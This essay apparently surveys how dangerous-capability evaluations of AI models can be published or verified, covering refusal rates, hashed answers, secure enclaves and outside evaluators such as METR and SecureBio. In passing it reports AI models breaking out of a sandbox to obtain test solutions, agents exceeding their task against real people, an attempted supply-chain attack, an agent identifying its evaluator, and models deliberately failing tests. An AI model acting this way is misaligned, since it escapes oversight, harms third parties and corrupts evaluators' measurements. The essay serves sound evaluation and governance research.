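A model can also get a low score because its safeguards make it refuse tasks. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of models and supporting software on 61 legitimate research tasks. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%. A model that could do 80% of the tasks but refused half of them at random would finish only 40%. That score would greatly understate what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

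For example, Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.8 would probably match or exceed the previous version on risky biology if it had no safeguards.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should test each model both with and without safeguards, because the right response depends on both results. A test without safeguards estimates what an attacker could do after getting past them or stealing the model. A test with safeguards shows how often the model helps with dangerous requests in normal use.

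| | With safeguards, it reliably refuses | With safeguards, it often helps |
|---|---|---|
| **Without safeguards, it lacks dangerous skills** | Probably safe to release, even for download | May be safe now, but later models will need better safeguards |
| **Without safeguards, it has dangerous skills** | May be safe as a hosted service, if the company protects the model from theft | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

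Bowen and colleagues found that few companies published test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic reported on versions that seldom refused, but didn't say how seldom, and Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards on. Meta published a single sentence about its tests of Llama 3.1 for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and didn't say which version it had tested.

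Bowen and colleagues then compared four models that are now long out of date. They estimated each model's knowledge using the public chemistry questions from WMDP, which are so mild that models almost never refuse them. They also rewrote some of the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70% to 75% of the multiple-choice questions right, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with only 10% to 15%. If 60% were the highest safe score on the knowledge questions, GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards before release, while o1 might be acceptable as a hosted service. Neither score alone would have shown this difference.

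Thirty-nine chemistry questions are too few to judge a model's safety, and Bowen and colleagues don't claim to have judged it. But they could make the comparison only because Li and colleagues had published WMDP. Publishing more questions won't solve the whole problem, because outsiders usually can't test a version of the model that has no safeguards. The developer has to run that test or give somebody else access.

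Publishing both scores together could help an attacker choose a model. Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies could publish only whether a model had crossed a threshold and give the details confidentially to a government institute. Refusal rates are also a poor substitute for measuring what a model can produce. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a test called SPIKE-Bench, in which a model's tendency to refuse did not reliably indicate how risky its protein designs were.

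### A fair comparison

On present evidence, open development is good for catching wrong answer keys, weak elicitation, missing expert scores and conclusions that don't follow from the results. These mistakes often make a model look safer than it is. Publishing the questions makes it more likely that models will memorise them, be deliberately trained to the test or recognise it. But most of the mistakes in companies' reports came to light without anyone publishing a full set of questions and answers, so the case for publishing methods and results is much stronger than the case for publishing answer keys.

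Researchers could measure the trade-off with questions on a harmless topic, such as baking. They would commission 400 questions from the same writers and split them randomly in half. They would publish one half with its answers and invite corrections. A small closed team with a realistic budget and no outside help would check the other half.

A year later, experts who didn't know which half was public would count the remaining errors in both. New models would also be tested on both halves. A higher score on the public half, after allowing for the errors, would suggest memorisation. With 200 questions in each half, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to ten percentage points. The experiment would probably detect the 18-point effect in the earlier example, but not a small one.

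The researchers would also need to know which half better predicted what people could do with a model's help. SecureBio proposes looking for test results that track success in uplift studies, so that evaluators could use cheap tests to estimate what a study would find. By its estimate, a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a large enough uplift study costs millions. A study of baking would cost much less than one of virology. But developers would have little reason to cheat on a baking test, so the experiment would probably underestimate how much they would train to a published test that could delay a release.

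## Can the method be published while the dangerous content stays hidden?

Evaluators can largely publish their methods while keeping the dangerous content hidden. They can explain how a test works, and even prove that it took place, without publishing the questions. But each way of doing this requires outsiders to take something on trust, often whether the test measures the real danger at all. This approach also fails for detailed threat models and the best elicitation methods, because the method itself is what an attacker would want.

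### Harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks

To choose a proxy task, an evaluator takes a hard step from the threat model, lists the skills it needs, and looks for a harmless task that needs the same skills. In the bread test, where a well-risen loaf stands for a catastrophe, the evaluator couldn't publish questions about dough but could publish questions about yoghurt. Both depend on live microbes that too much heat kills, and a beginner can't easily see what went wrong with either. Anyone could then read the yoghurt questions, correct errors in the answer key, and run the test on a new model.

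But making yoghurt doesn't involve kneading or judging whether flour is too weak, so a model might do badly on the yoghurt questions, be wrongly cleared by the test, and still be excellent at rescuing dough. To check for this, the evaluator could privately give several models both the yoghurt and the dough questions and publish only how closely the scores agree, much as WMDP did with its private biology questions. Even if the scores agree for today's models, they may not once new models get nearly all the yoghurt questions right.

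Biology tests may be reaching that point. In April 2026, SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the models exceeded every expert human score on its fixed-question tests. They also did well on tasks that an agent carries out, but those results were less conclusive. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities for AI safety with contributions from researchers and officials from 11 countries, warns that AI tests often have weak external validity, meaning that a good score may not carry over to real conditions.

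Even the answer format can change what a proxy appears to show. In 2025 OpenAI gave its o1 and o3 models an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test in a multiple-choice format with one correct option per question. Both scored 59%, which suggested no progress from o1 to o3. When SecureBio later required the models to identify every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that scores on the easier format may have hit a ceiling. Outsiders could spot this because both organisations had published their formats and scores, although the questions were private.

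It's harder for outsiders to check the argument that connects a proxy to the real danger. The Frontier Model Forum recommends sharing detailed interpretations of proxy results only within trusted networks. McCaslin and colleagues ask for at least a short public explanation. In their invented example, a developer uses laboratory troubleshooting as a proxy because its expert consultants often describe troubleshooting as a necessary step towards harm. The developer admits that about 30% of the questions concern a narrow set of techniques that most attackers probably wouldn't use. A critic could reasonably ask who the consultants were, or why the developer kept those questions.

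### Publishing the design and hiding the questions

An evaluator can also test the dangerous subject directly and keep the questions private. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the questions, the answer key, and the rules for marking answers and combining the marks into a score. The design is an account of what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. They recommend keeping the content private, replacing it regularly, and publishing the full design.

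Their main precedent is the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Outsiders can judge whether the exam is any good without seeing next month's questions. NIST tests face-recognition software similarly. It often keeps the test data secret even afterward, but publishes its protocols, error rates and findings on demographic bias.

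Truong and colleagues are worried about contamination and cheating rather than dangerous questions, and their comparison with the College Board is weaker for weapons tests. The College Board can check its test by following students through university, but an evaluator can't wait to see which high-scoring models help somebody start an epidemic. The evidence for a biology test therefore has to come from proxies, uplift studies and expert opinion, some of which may also be hazardous.

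Hiding the scoring rule can discourage cheating. Truong and colleagues cite an economic model in which an examiner announces two possible sets of weights and then picks one at random. Suppose the bread test has a warning level of 60%, and diagnosis and remedy count for either 80% and 20% of the score or the reverse. A model gets 70% on both parts, and its developer wants it to look safe. If the developer trains it to get 30% of the remedies right, it will score 38% when remedies count for more but 62% when diagnosis does. To be sure of a score below 60%, the developer has to make the model worse at both, which is roughly what the evaluator wants. The result assumes that the developer dislikes gambling and knows its model's strengths better than the evaluator does.

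Critics can't check whether a conclusion follows from a score if the scoring rule is secret. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to publish both the scoring method and the scores that would count as evidence of danger or safety. That seems right when a company tests its own model, because the company already knows the rule and secrecy would only hinder its critics. An outside evaluator has a better reason to hide the scoring weights, at least until the test is over.

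Private questions also leak to developers when the test runs on their own services. Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards, tries to exclude models that may already have seen its prompts. It also sells training data to AI developers, which Truong and colleagues identify as a possible conflict of interest.

Secrecy also doesn't stop a company from choosing which results to publish. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between anonymous models, and published only the strongest result. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a company would be tempted to publish only the weakest result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, therefore calls for evaluators to disclose otherwise unreported tests of earlier versions of a model.

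### What a full report would contain

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to specify what developers should publish about chemical and biological benchmarks. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, how the test is built and marked, elicitation, the model's results, human comparison scores, and the conclusions. A developer earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting its fuller version. For the threat model, the developer must at least state the type of attacker, the route to harm and the AI capability that would matter. For full credit, it must also explain why the test suits that threat and acknowledge any major limitations.

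Under the standard, a developer should give a sample question and answer but may redact most of both. McCaslin and colleagues print an invented example that hides the organism, the property in question and every step of the procedure. A reader can still learn that the task calls for a long written plan instead of a choice between four options, and that the question is slightly harder than the median for the test.

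A developer can omit other sensitive details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report. Readers then know that someone outside the company has seen the details, but they have to rely on that body's competence and independence.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compares three reports from spring 2025 with the standard, which came out a few months later. For its best-documented test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria. OpenAI's o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report never met more than 5 of 19.

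Many of the gaps were unrelated to secrecy. Google DeepMind gave margins of error for its virology scores but no human scores, while the other two companies did the reverse. Adding published expert scores showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on three more, although the virology comparison mixed an easier format with a harder one. The original report showed only that the model had improved on earlier Gemini models.

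All three reports failed the same seven criteria. Each left out sample questions, full elicitation details and a concrete statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic's report included a private 33-question test of knowledge about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether it required recalling facts or making plans, which one redacted question would have shown.

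These reports were among the most detailed of their time, so other companies probably did worse. They are more than a year old, and no later STREAM scores appear to be public. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table of what developers disclose, lists details of Anthropic's elicitation set-up, comparison scores and thresholds. STREAM is voluntary, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the EU AI Act and a California law, SB 53, sometimes require companies to share some information about risks.

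McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to measure reporting, so a company could earn a perfect score by honestly describing a useless test. Critics would at least have the information they needed to point out that the test was useless.

The Frontier Model Forum sorts information into three tiers: public, shared within trusted networks, and private. For several kinds of information, the tier can depend on the result. For example, a company might normally name the model it tested but leave the name out after finding a serious weakness. This hides the name, but regular readers may take the omission as a clue, like the silence that Flyorov noticed. The Forum would share details of a specific weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

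### Answers that nobody can read

Paul Bricman's *Hashmarks* (2023) proposed publishing a test's questions in plain text and its answers only as hashes. A hash function turns any text into a string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to recover the text from the string. Websites use hashes to check passwords without storing them.

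Suppose an expert writes the question "What is the scientific name of baker's yeast?", whose answer is *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*. The expert joins the question to the answer, hashes the combined text, and sends the question and the hash to an auditor. The auditor passes the question alone to other experts, who answer it and hash their answers in the same way. If enough of them reply and the hashes match, the auditor keeps the question. The auditor can thus confirm agreement without seeing an answer.

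The auditor then publishes the questions and hashes. Any developer can put the questions to a model, hash its answers and count the matches, without asking permission or revealing the model to anyone.

The answers have to match exactly. A model that answered "*S. cerevisiae*" would be right, but the hash of its answer wouldn't match. The method works for the standard name of a chemical but not for advice on rescuing dough, which bakers could word in many ways. It therefore can't be used for most practical troubleshooting.

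An attacker can also guess the answers. If a question has 10,000 plausible answers and each takes one second to hash, a computer can try them all in under three hours. Bricman recommends a deliberately slow hash that takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. An honest developer can still check one answer to each of 300 questions in five hours, but the slower hash doesn't delay an attacker enough to prevent guessing.

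| Attacker's set-up | Longest time to find one answer |
|---|---|
| 10,000 candidates, one second each, one core | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 10,000 candidates, one minute each, one core | 7 days |
| 10,000 candidates, one minute each, 100 cores | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Best 100 candidates from an AI model, one minute each, one core | 1 hour 40 minutes |

The computing time needed to guess the answers is cheap. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) lists a four-core cloud machine at 19 cents an hour. At that price, trying all 10,000 possible answers to one question with the slow hash would cost about $8. Each hash includes its question, a technique called salting, so the attacker has to start again for every question, but recovering all 300 answers would still cost only about $2,400.

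The last row of the table becomes more of a problem as models improve. A model that can't reliably give the right answer first may still include it among its best hundred guesses, and an attacker can check each guess against the published hash to find the right one. Without the hash, the attacker might have needed to run an experiment. Bricman replies that a hashmark only has to make cracking the answers harder than learning them some other way, and that a model able to guess so well already contains some of the knowledge. But an attacker with such a model still gains a lot from learning which of its hundred guesses is right.

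Hiding the answers also doesn't help if the questions themselves are dangerous. Readers who see a question about how to overcome a particular obstacle learn that the obstacle exists, that it matters, and that somebody knows a way past it. Bricman recognises this attention hazard and adds that conspicuously hiding the answers may attract people who enjoy cracking codes.

One remedy is to hide the sensitive questions among harmless ones, but this makes the score less informative. If only 30 of 300 questions matter, a model could score 90% and miss all 30, or score 10% and get all 30 right. Bricman thinks both cases may be extremely unlikely, but less extreme versions would also be misleading. Some questions would also be unsafe to publish however many harmless ones surrounded them.

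### Proving that a test took place

Hashmarks don't stop a developer from lying about its score. For cases where evaluators can't publish everything, *Evaluation Cards* mentions a simpler use of hashes that can prevent some dishonesty. Before running a test, the evaluator publishes a hash of the questions, the marking scheme and the warning level. An auditor who later sees the originals can hash them again to confirm that nobody changed them after the results came in.

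Hashing the warning level alone wouldn't hide it either, because anyone could try all 101 whole percentages. The evaluator therefore adds a long random string before hashing and reveals the string only to the auditor. This procedure, called a cryptographic commitment, shows that the test stayed the same. It doesn't show that the company ran the test, or that it reported every test it ran.

Secure enclaves can provide stronger evidence. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose memory is encrypted, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Schnabl and colleagues designed a way to run a secret test on a secret model inside one:

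1. The enclave starts from software that anyone can inspect, and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software and the key.
2. The developer encrypts its model for the enclave, and the auditor does the same with the questions and marking code. Neither can read what the other has sent.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall score.
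4. It also publishes a signed record that ties the score to hashes of the model, the questions and the marking code.

Members of the public who later use the model through another enclave can check that it is the one that got the published score. This would stop a company from testing a weak model and releasing a stronger one. The *Singapore Consensus* calls for this kind of testing, in which the evaluator can't copy the model and the developer can't find out exactly what the evaluator asked.

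Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and used it to run 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks on a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit the available memory. The enclave ran on ordinary processors, which cost 21.7 times as much as a graphics processor for the same work, and using the enclave roughly doubled that cost. The enclave produced fewer than two tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on the graphics processor.

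Despite these ratios, a benchmark is small enough that a company could easily accept the cost and delay before a major release. At the prototype's rates, 300 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $17 and take two days, compared with 36 cents and 25 minutes on the graphics processor. Model size is a much bigger obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on graphics processors to cut the overhead to about five times, but they wrote in 2025 that such enclaves could not yet span several processors, as the largest models require.

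Testing a compressed copy avoids the memory limit, and the enclave can certify that the copy came from the full model. But the compressed Llama scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. A dangerous-capability evaluation of a compressed copy could therefore miss a skill that the full model has.

Users also have to trust the company that made the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Running the test on several makers' hardware would make the score more believable, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak both the model and the questions. The answers are also in the same enclave as the model. Schnabl and colleagues run the model in a sandbox, a restricted area within the enclave, which would have to be very secure to keep the model from reaching the answers. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox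 to get a test's solutions.

With a zero-knowledge proof, nobody has to trust the hardware maker. It proves mathematically that a computer carried out a stated calculation correctly, and it reveals nothing else about the secret inputs. In principle, a developer could prove that a particular model got a particular score without showing anyone the model. By 2024, researchers had built software that does this for some AI models, but Schnabl and colleagues describe it as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach. The software is probably too slow to be practical for a frontier model that writes thousands of words per answer.

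Neither an enclave nor a proof can show that the questions were sensible or that the model was trying its best. If a model deliberately fails, the enclave will still certify the low score. Both methods work best when a computer can mark the answers. If experts have to mark them, the answers must leave the enclave, and readers have to trust the experts as well.

### When the method is the dangerous part

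All these techniques depend on the method being safe to describe. A detailed threat model is not safe to publish, because it identifies the steps that attackers find hardest. The Frontier Model Forum would share fully specified threat models only within trusted networks, and would keep those for the most severe threats mostly private even within those networks.

Elicitation creates a similar problem. The *Singapore Consensus* encourages developers to warn one another when a new system could be widely misused, but notes that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system "could be sensitive to share". Many experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum wanted the methods made public, but too few agreed for the Forum to recommend it.

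Some of them also argued that a company should disclose more when it says its model lacks a dangerous skill. Outsiders need to check that claim most carefully, and publishing tests of a harmless model seems fairly safe. But an elicitation method that gets nothing dangerous out of this year's model may work on next year's. A threat model can also be dangerous whatever the test finds, because it describes the attacker's problem rather than the AI model.

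A public version therefore has to be less detailed, but it should still contain enough detail for someone to argue that it is wrong. The bread test shows roughly where the limits are.

| Public statement | What a critic could say | What an attacker would learn |
|---|---|---|
| "We tested whether the model helps people to bake." | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| "We considered untrained home cooks with $100 and one month. We think their main difficulty is working out why a dough has failed. A score below 60% would reassure us." | Why not trained cooks, or $1,000? Why 60%? | Diagnosis is harder than mixing |
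| "Most of these cooks fail because they add the yeast to hot milk." | Whether that is really the commonest mistake | The mistake to avoid |

The middle row is about as detailed as an invented threat model that McCaslin and colleagues offer as good practice. It describes a small group trying to make a known dangerous agent with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree. It also lists specialised laboratory techniques as a major barrier for many such people, without specifying which ones. A critic with no hazardous knowledge could still object that a trained biologist might join the group, or that $15,000 is too little.

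The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing the hours spent on elicitation and the general principles behind it, such as whether the model could use tools. Evaluators could add a graph of the best score against the hours worked, which wouldn't reveal any of the techniques. If a team raised a model's score from 40% to 55% in its first 100 hours and to 56% in the next 100, it had probably got most of what its methods could offer. If the score had instead reached 68% and was still climbing, a critic could fairly say that the team had stopped too soon.

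A flat line might also mean that the team had run out of ideas. Outsiders with better tools and prompts raised a score from 5% to 100% on a set of hacking tests that Meta designed, and a graph of the original testers' efforts might have looked flat. A reviewer has to know which techniques the team tried to notice a missing one. Similarly, a public threat model lets readers question the attacker's budget, but a reviewer who suspects that the evaluator picked the wrong step as the hard one needs to see the full version.

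## Can a few trusted outsiders stand in for public scrutiny?

A company that won't publish part of an evaluation can still let vetted outsiders use it under controlled conditions, which is called structured access. IBBIS shares the DNA-screening data this way, and AI companies have begun to do the same with unreleased models and internal test results. Vetted outsiders have already found faults that the public had no way of finding. However, the company usually chooses these outsiders and often has some say over what they publish.

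### Who gets in, and who controls the report

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving staff of the evaluation group METR nearly the same access as its own employees. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the company gave the six-person team computers and somewhere to work. The criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) include knowing how tests of advanced models can go wrong, holding no shares in the company, and not depending on it financially. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to others, including Hugging Face.

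The rules on publication vary, even between the same two organisations. In September, METR (2026) summarised a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Readers can't tell what Anthropic changed. For a longer assessment that METR published in November, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could reveal that material had been removed and whether the findings depended on it.

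Anthropic has no veto over whether METR publishes its risk analysis, according to 春夏冬. But a company without a veto over an evaluator's conclusions can still remove much of the evidence for them.

### Three levels of access

The European Union's code of practice tells AI developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels, each combining access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

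| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Working days | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: black-box | Send prompts and read the answers and reasoning, including from versions that seldom refuse | Broad topics in the training data; how the safety filters work; brief statements about internal results | At least 20 | Protects secrets best, but finds mostly obvious problems |
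| 2: grey-box | Also retrain the model on their own data and see the probability it gives each possible next word | Also the methods behind internal tests, and detailed settings | At least 20 | Draws out more hidden skills, but leaks could help attackers or rivals |
| 3: white-box | Also inspect and change the model's internal workings | Also full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 | Probably the most accurate, but theft would do the most damage |

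Black-box testing depends heavily on which prompts the evaluators try. Retraining the model can bring out skills that prompts miss, and seeing the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs gives more precise results from fewer attempts. But those probabilities can also reveal the model's size and design. An evaluator who retrains the model may discover ways around its safeguards that would be useful to a thief. With white-box access, a dishonest evaluator might reconstruct parts of the model.

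Charnock and colleagues think developers can control most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, recording what evaluators do, and giving them accounts that expire. They suggest confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms for documents. They consider the second level clearly feasible. As of January 2026, when they wrote, no outside evaluator appeared to have tried white-box testing on a closed frontier model.

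They grade disclosure separately, as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For internal test results, minimal disclosure might be a yes-or-no statement, such as OpenAI's assurance to METR that OpenAI's results didn't contradict METR's. Substantial disclosure would describe the methods, and comprehensive disclosure would include full transcripts. An evaluator can use transcripts to see whether a model failed because it lacked the skill or because the test was poor, but they may also contain details about pathogens or gaps in safeguards.

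More of one kind of access doesn't fully make up for too little of another. An evaluator who has three days to read a thousand pages of internal reports won't get much out of them. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

A recent test of OpenAI's flagship model shows what outsiders can achieve with good access. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the test's timetable.

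| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio received access |
| 30 October | SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplied updated versions that it was considering for launch |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivered its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI released the model |
| 2 December | SecureBio published a summary |

SecureBio had 15 working days between first access and the final report, but it had the updated versions for only the last week. That was still an improvement on April, when it had a week in total to test GPT-5.5.

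OpenAI supplied several variants of the same model with different safeguards. One had neither trained refusals nor filters for biology. Another had the filters switched off but kept the trained refusals. Others had the full safeguards that the public would get.

The variant with its filters off had a serious gap. One of SecureBio's tests measures whether an AI agent can get around the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Earlier pre-release models refused every request even without filters, but this variant refused only 2.1%. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but SecureBio warned that the same help might work for the dangerous sequence.

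After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a corrected variant that refused every request in the test even without the filters. The variants with full safeguards had blocked every request from the start, so an outsider with ordinary access would have seen nothing wrong. The gap still mattered because an attacker might get past the filters, and a company might switch them off for trusted customers.

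When OpenAI corrected its model, it knew which test the model had failed, so results on requests that SecureBio had held back would be a better check than a perfect score on the same test.

SecureBio published its scores, methods and limitations, and compared its work with AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluations. The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra, but did worse than Astra on two other biology tests. SecureBio also disclosed that the variant without safeguards scored 69.8% on the screening test. That score might interest an attacker, but OpenAI hasn't released the variant, and SecureBio published only after the repair.

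### METR's redacted report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns a different danger, that AI may be speeding up the development of more capable AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They conducted about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

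METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

METR could share its main conclusions freely, but it said Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

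They can also argue about some of the numbers. Bot Mutiny reports that benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. A critic could reasonably argue from this that "twice as fast" is too high.

The same critic couldn't properly examine the rest of METR's reasoning. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have reached a different figure from the same evidence. Readers can conclude that a competent group looked closely and believes the acceleration is real, but they can't tell how much the estimate depends on that group's judgement.

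METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, the company publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR had also read an unpublished version, which gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

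The public statement was consistent with that estimate but left out how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public would have had little chance of learning about this disagreement if no one had read both versions.

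### Should evaluators publish their evidence?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra thinks it is too early to talk about outsiders "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra wants outsiders to behave more like scientists, investigating the important questions and showing other people what they found. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could judge its interpretation of the evidence for themselves.

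Cotra expects publishing the evidence to have three benefits. Companies would learn more from one another, because their researchers already read rivals' public reports, while sharing details with competitors in private is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from rapid progress than employees do, could help set safety standards. Publication would also show which evaluators were good at their work, making it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

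The first benefit conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's report. Cotra wants competitors to learn how a company monitors its AI agents, while Anthropic doesn't want them to learn how it makes progress faster. An evaluator can sometimes share the first without revealing the second, but that is difficult when the report is about how fast the company makes progress. Six weeks after Cotra's essay, METR published its assessment without most of its best evidence.

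Security is a stronger objection to publishing tests for biological weapons than to publishing tests for loss of control of AI, the risk that Cotra mainly discusses. A terrorist would learn little from a record of how often a model tried to avoid its monitors, but could find a full transcript of a biology test much more useful. Publishing evidence about loss of control still carries some risk, because future models may read how investigators caught earlier ones.

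Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to leave some things out, to protect commercial secrets or because they lack time to prepare them. METR didn't publish its prompts or code from its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, for instance. But even a heavily redacted report can help the public judge the evaluator. METR's November report included its uncertainty ranges and the result that fitted its conclusion least well.

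### Depending on the company being tested

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it accepted free use of the company's models. That removes one obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs Anthropic's permission to do another assessment, so it has a reason to soften its criticism.

So far, METR doesn't seem to have lost access because of its criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought, among other faults, that a staff survey had too small a sample and badly framed questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. This is encouraging, but METR is among the best-known evaluators, and a company might find it easier to drop a less prominent one.

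An outsider can also miss something because checking it isn't part of the job. METR noted that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, but it didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. It had a better opportunity to do so in 2025, when Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). After that review, METR acknowledged that its methods wouldn't withstand a developer trying to game them.

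Government evaluators may have no more power to insist on access. AISI can't legally compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic hadn't submitted a model to the institute.

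The US government had reversed its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). But the companies had launched the models on 22 September, so it was too late to test them before release. If a close ally with an experienced institute can lose access this easily, researchers in other countries have little reason to expect any. They may also be less willing to believe a safety verdict from a mostly American group.

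Structured access also tends to favour organisations that can afford secure computers and staff who are free for weeks at short notice. Academics rarely have either, and their careers depend on publishing work that a company might redact. Open-source developers are at a similar disadvantage, although Anthropic's talks with Hugging Face could lead to access for some of them. People in all these groups can point out a mistake in a public report without first persuading a company to trust them.

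### Keeping the tests secure

Each new evaluator also gives attackers another organisation to break into. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use publicly available models at METR's expense. In May, others systematically probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody saw anything sensitive in either incident, but it called both near-misses and spent more on security.

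The tests themselves can also do damage. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to go beyond their task. AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on.

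AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised three changes before resuming them. It tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs the tests and the environments they run in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work. On 1 October, AISI announced that it could resume most of its evaluations, though it had more security work to do.

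Tighter controls may make the tests less realistic. An agent that can't look up a tool online may fail a task that it would complete for a real attacker, so AISI may have to supply the tools itself. The pause also shows the danger of relying on a few evaluators, because AISI was still repairing its systems in September when the White House asked companies to withhold their models.

A model can also learn about its evaluator during a test. In April, AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a restricted environment on the institute's research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out that the institute was running it, identified one of the operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets therefore has to protect them from the models it tests as well as from thieves.

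### How many reviewers are enough?

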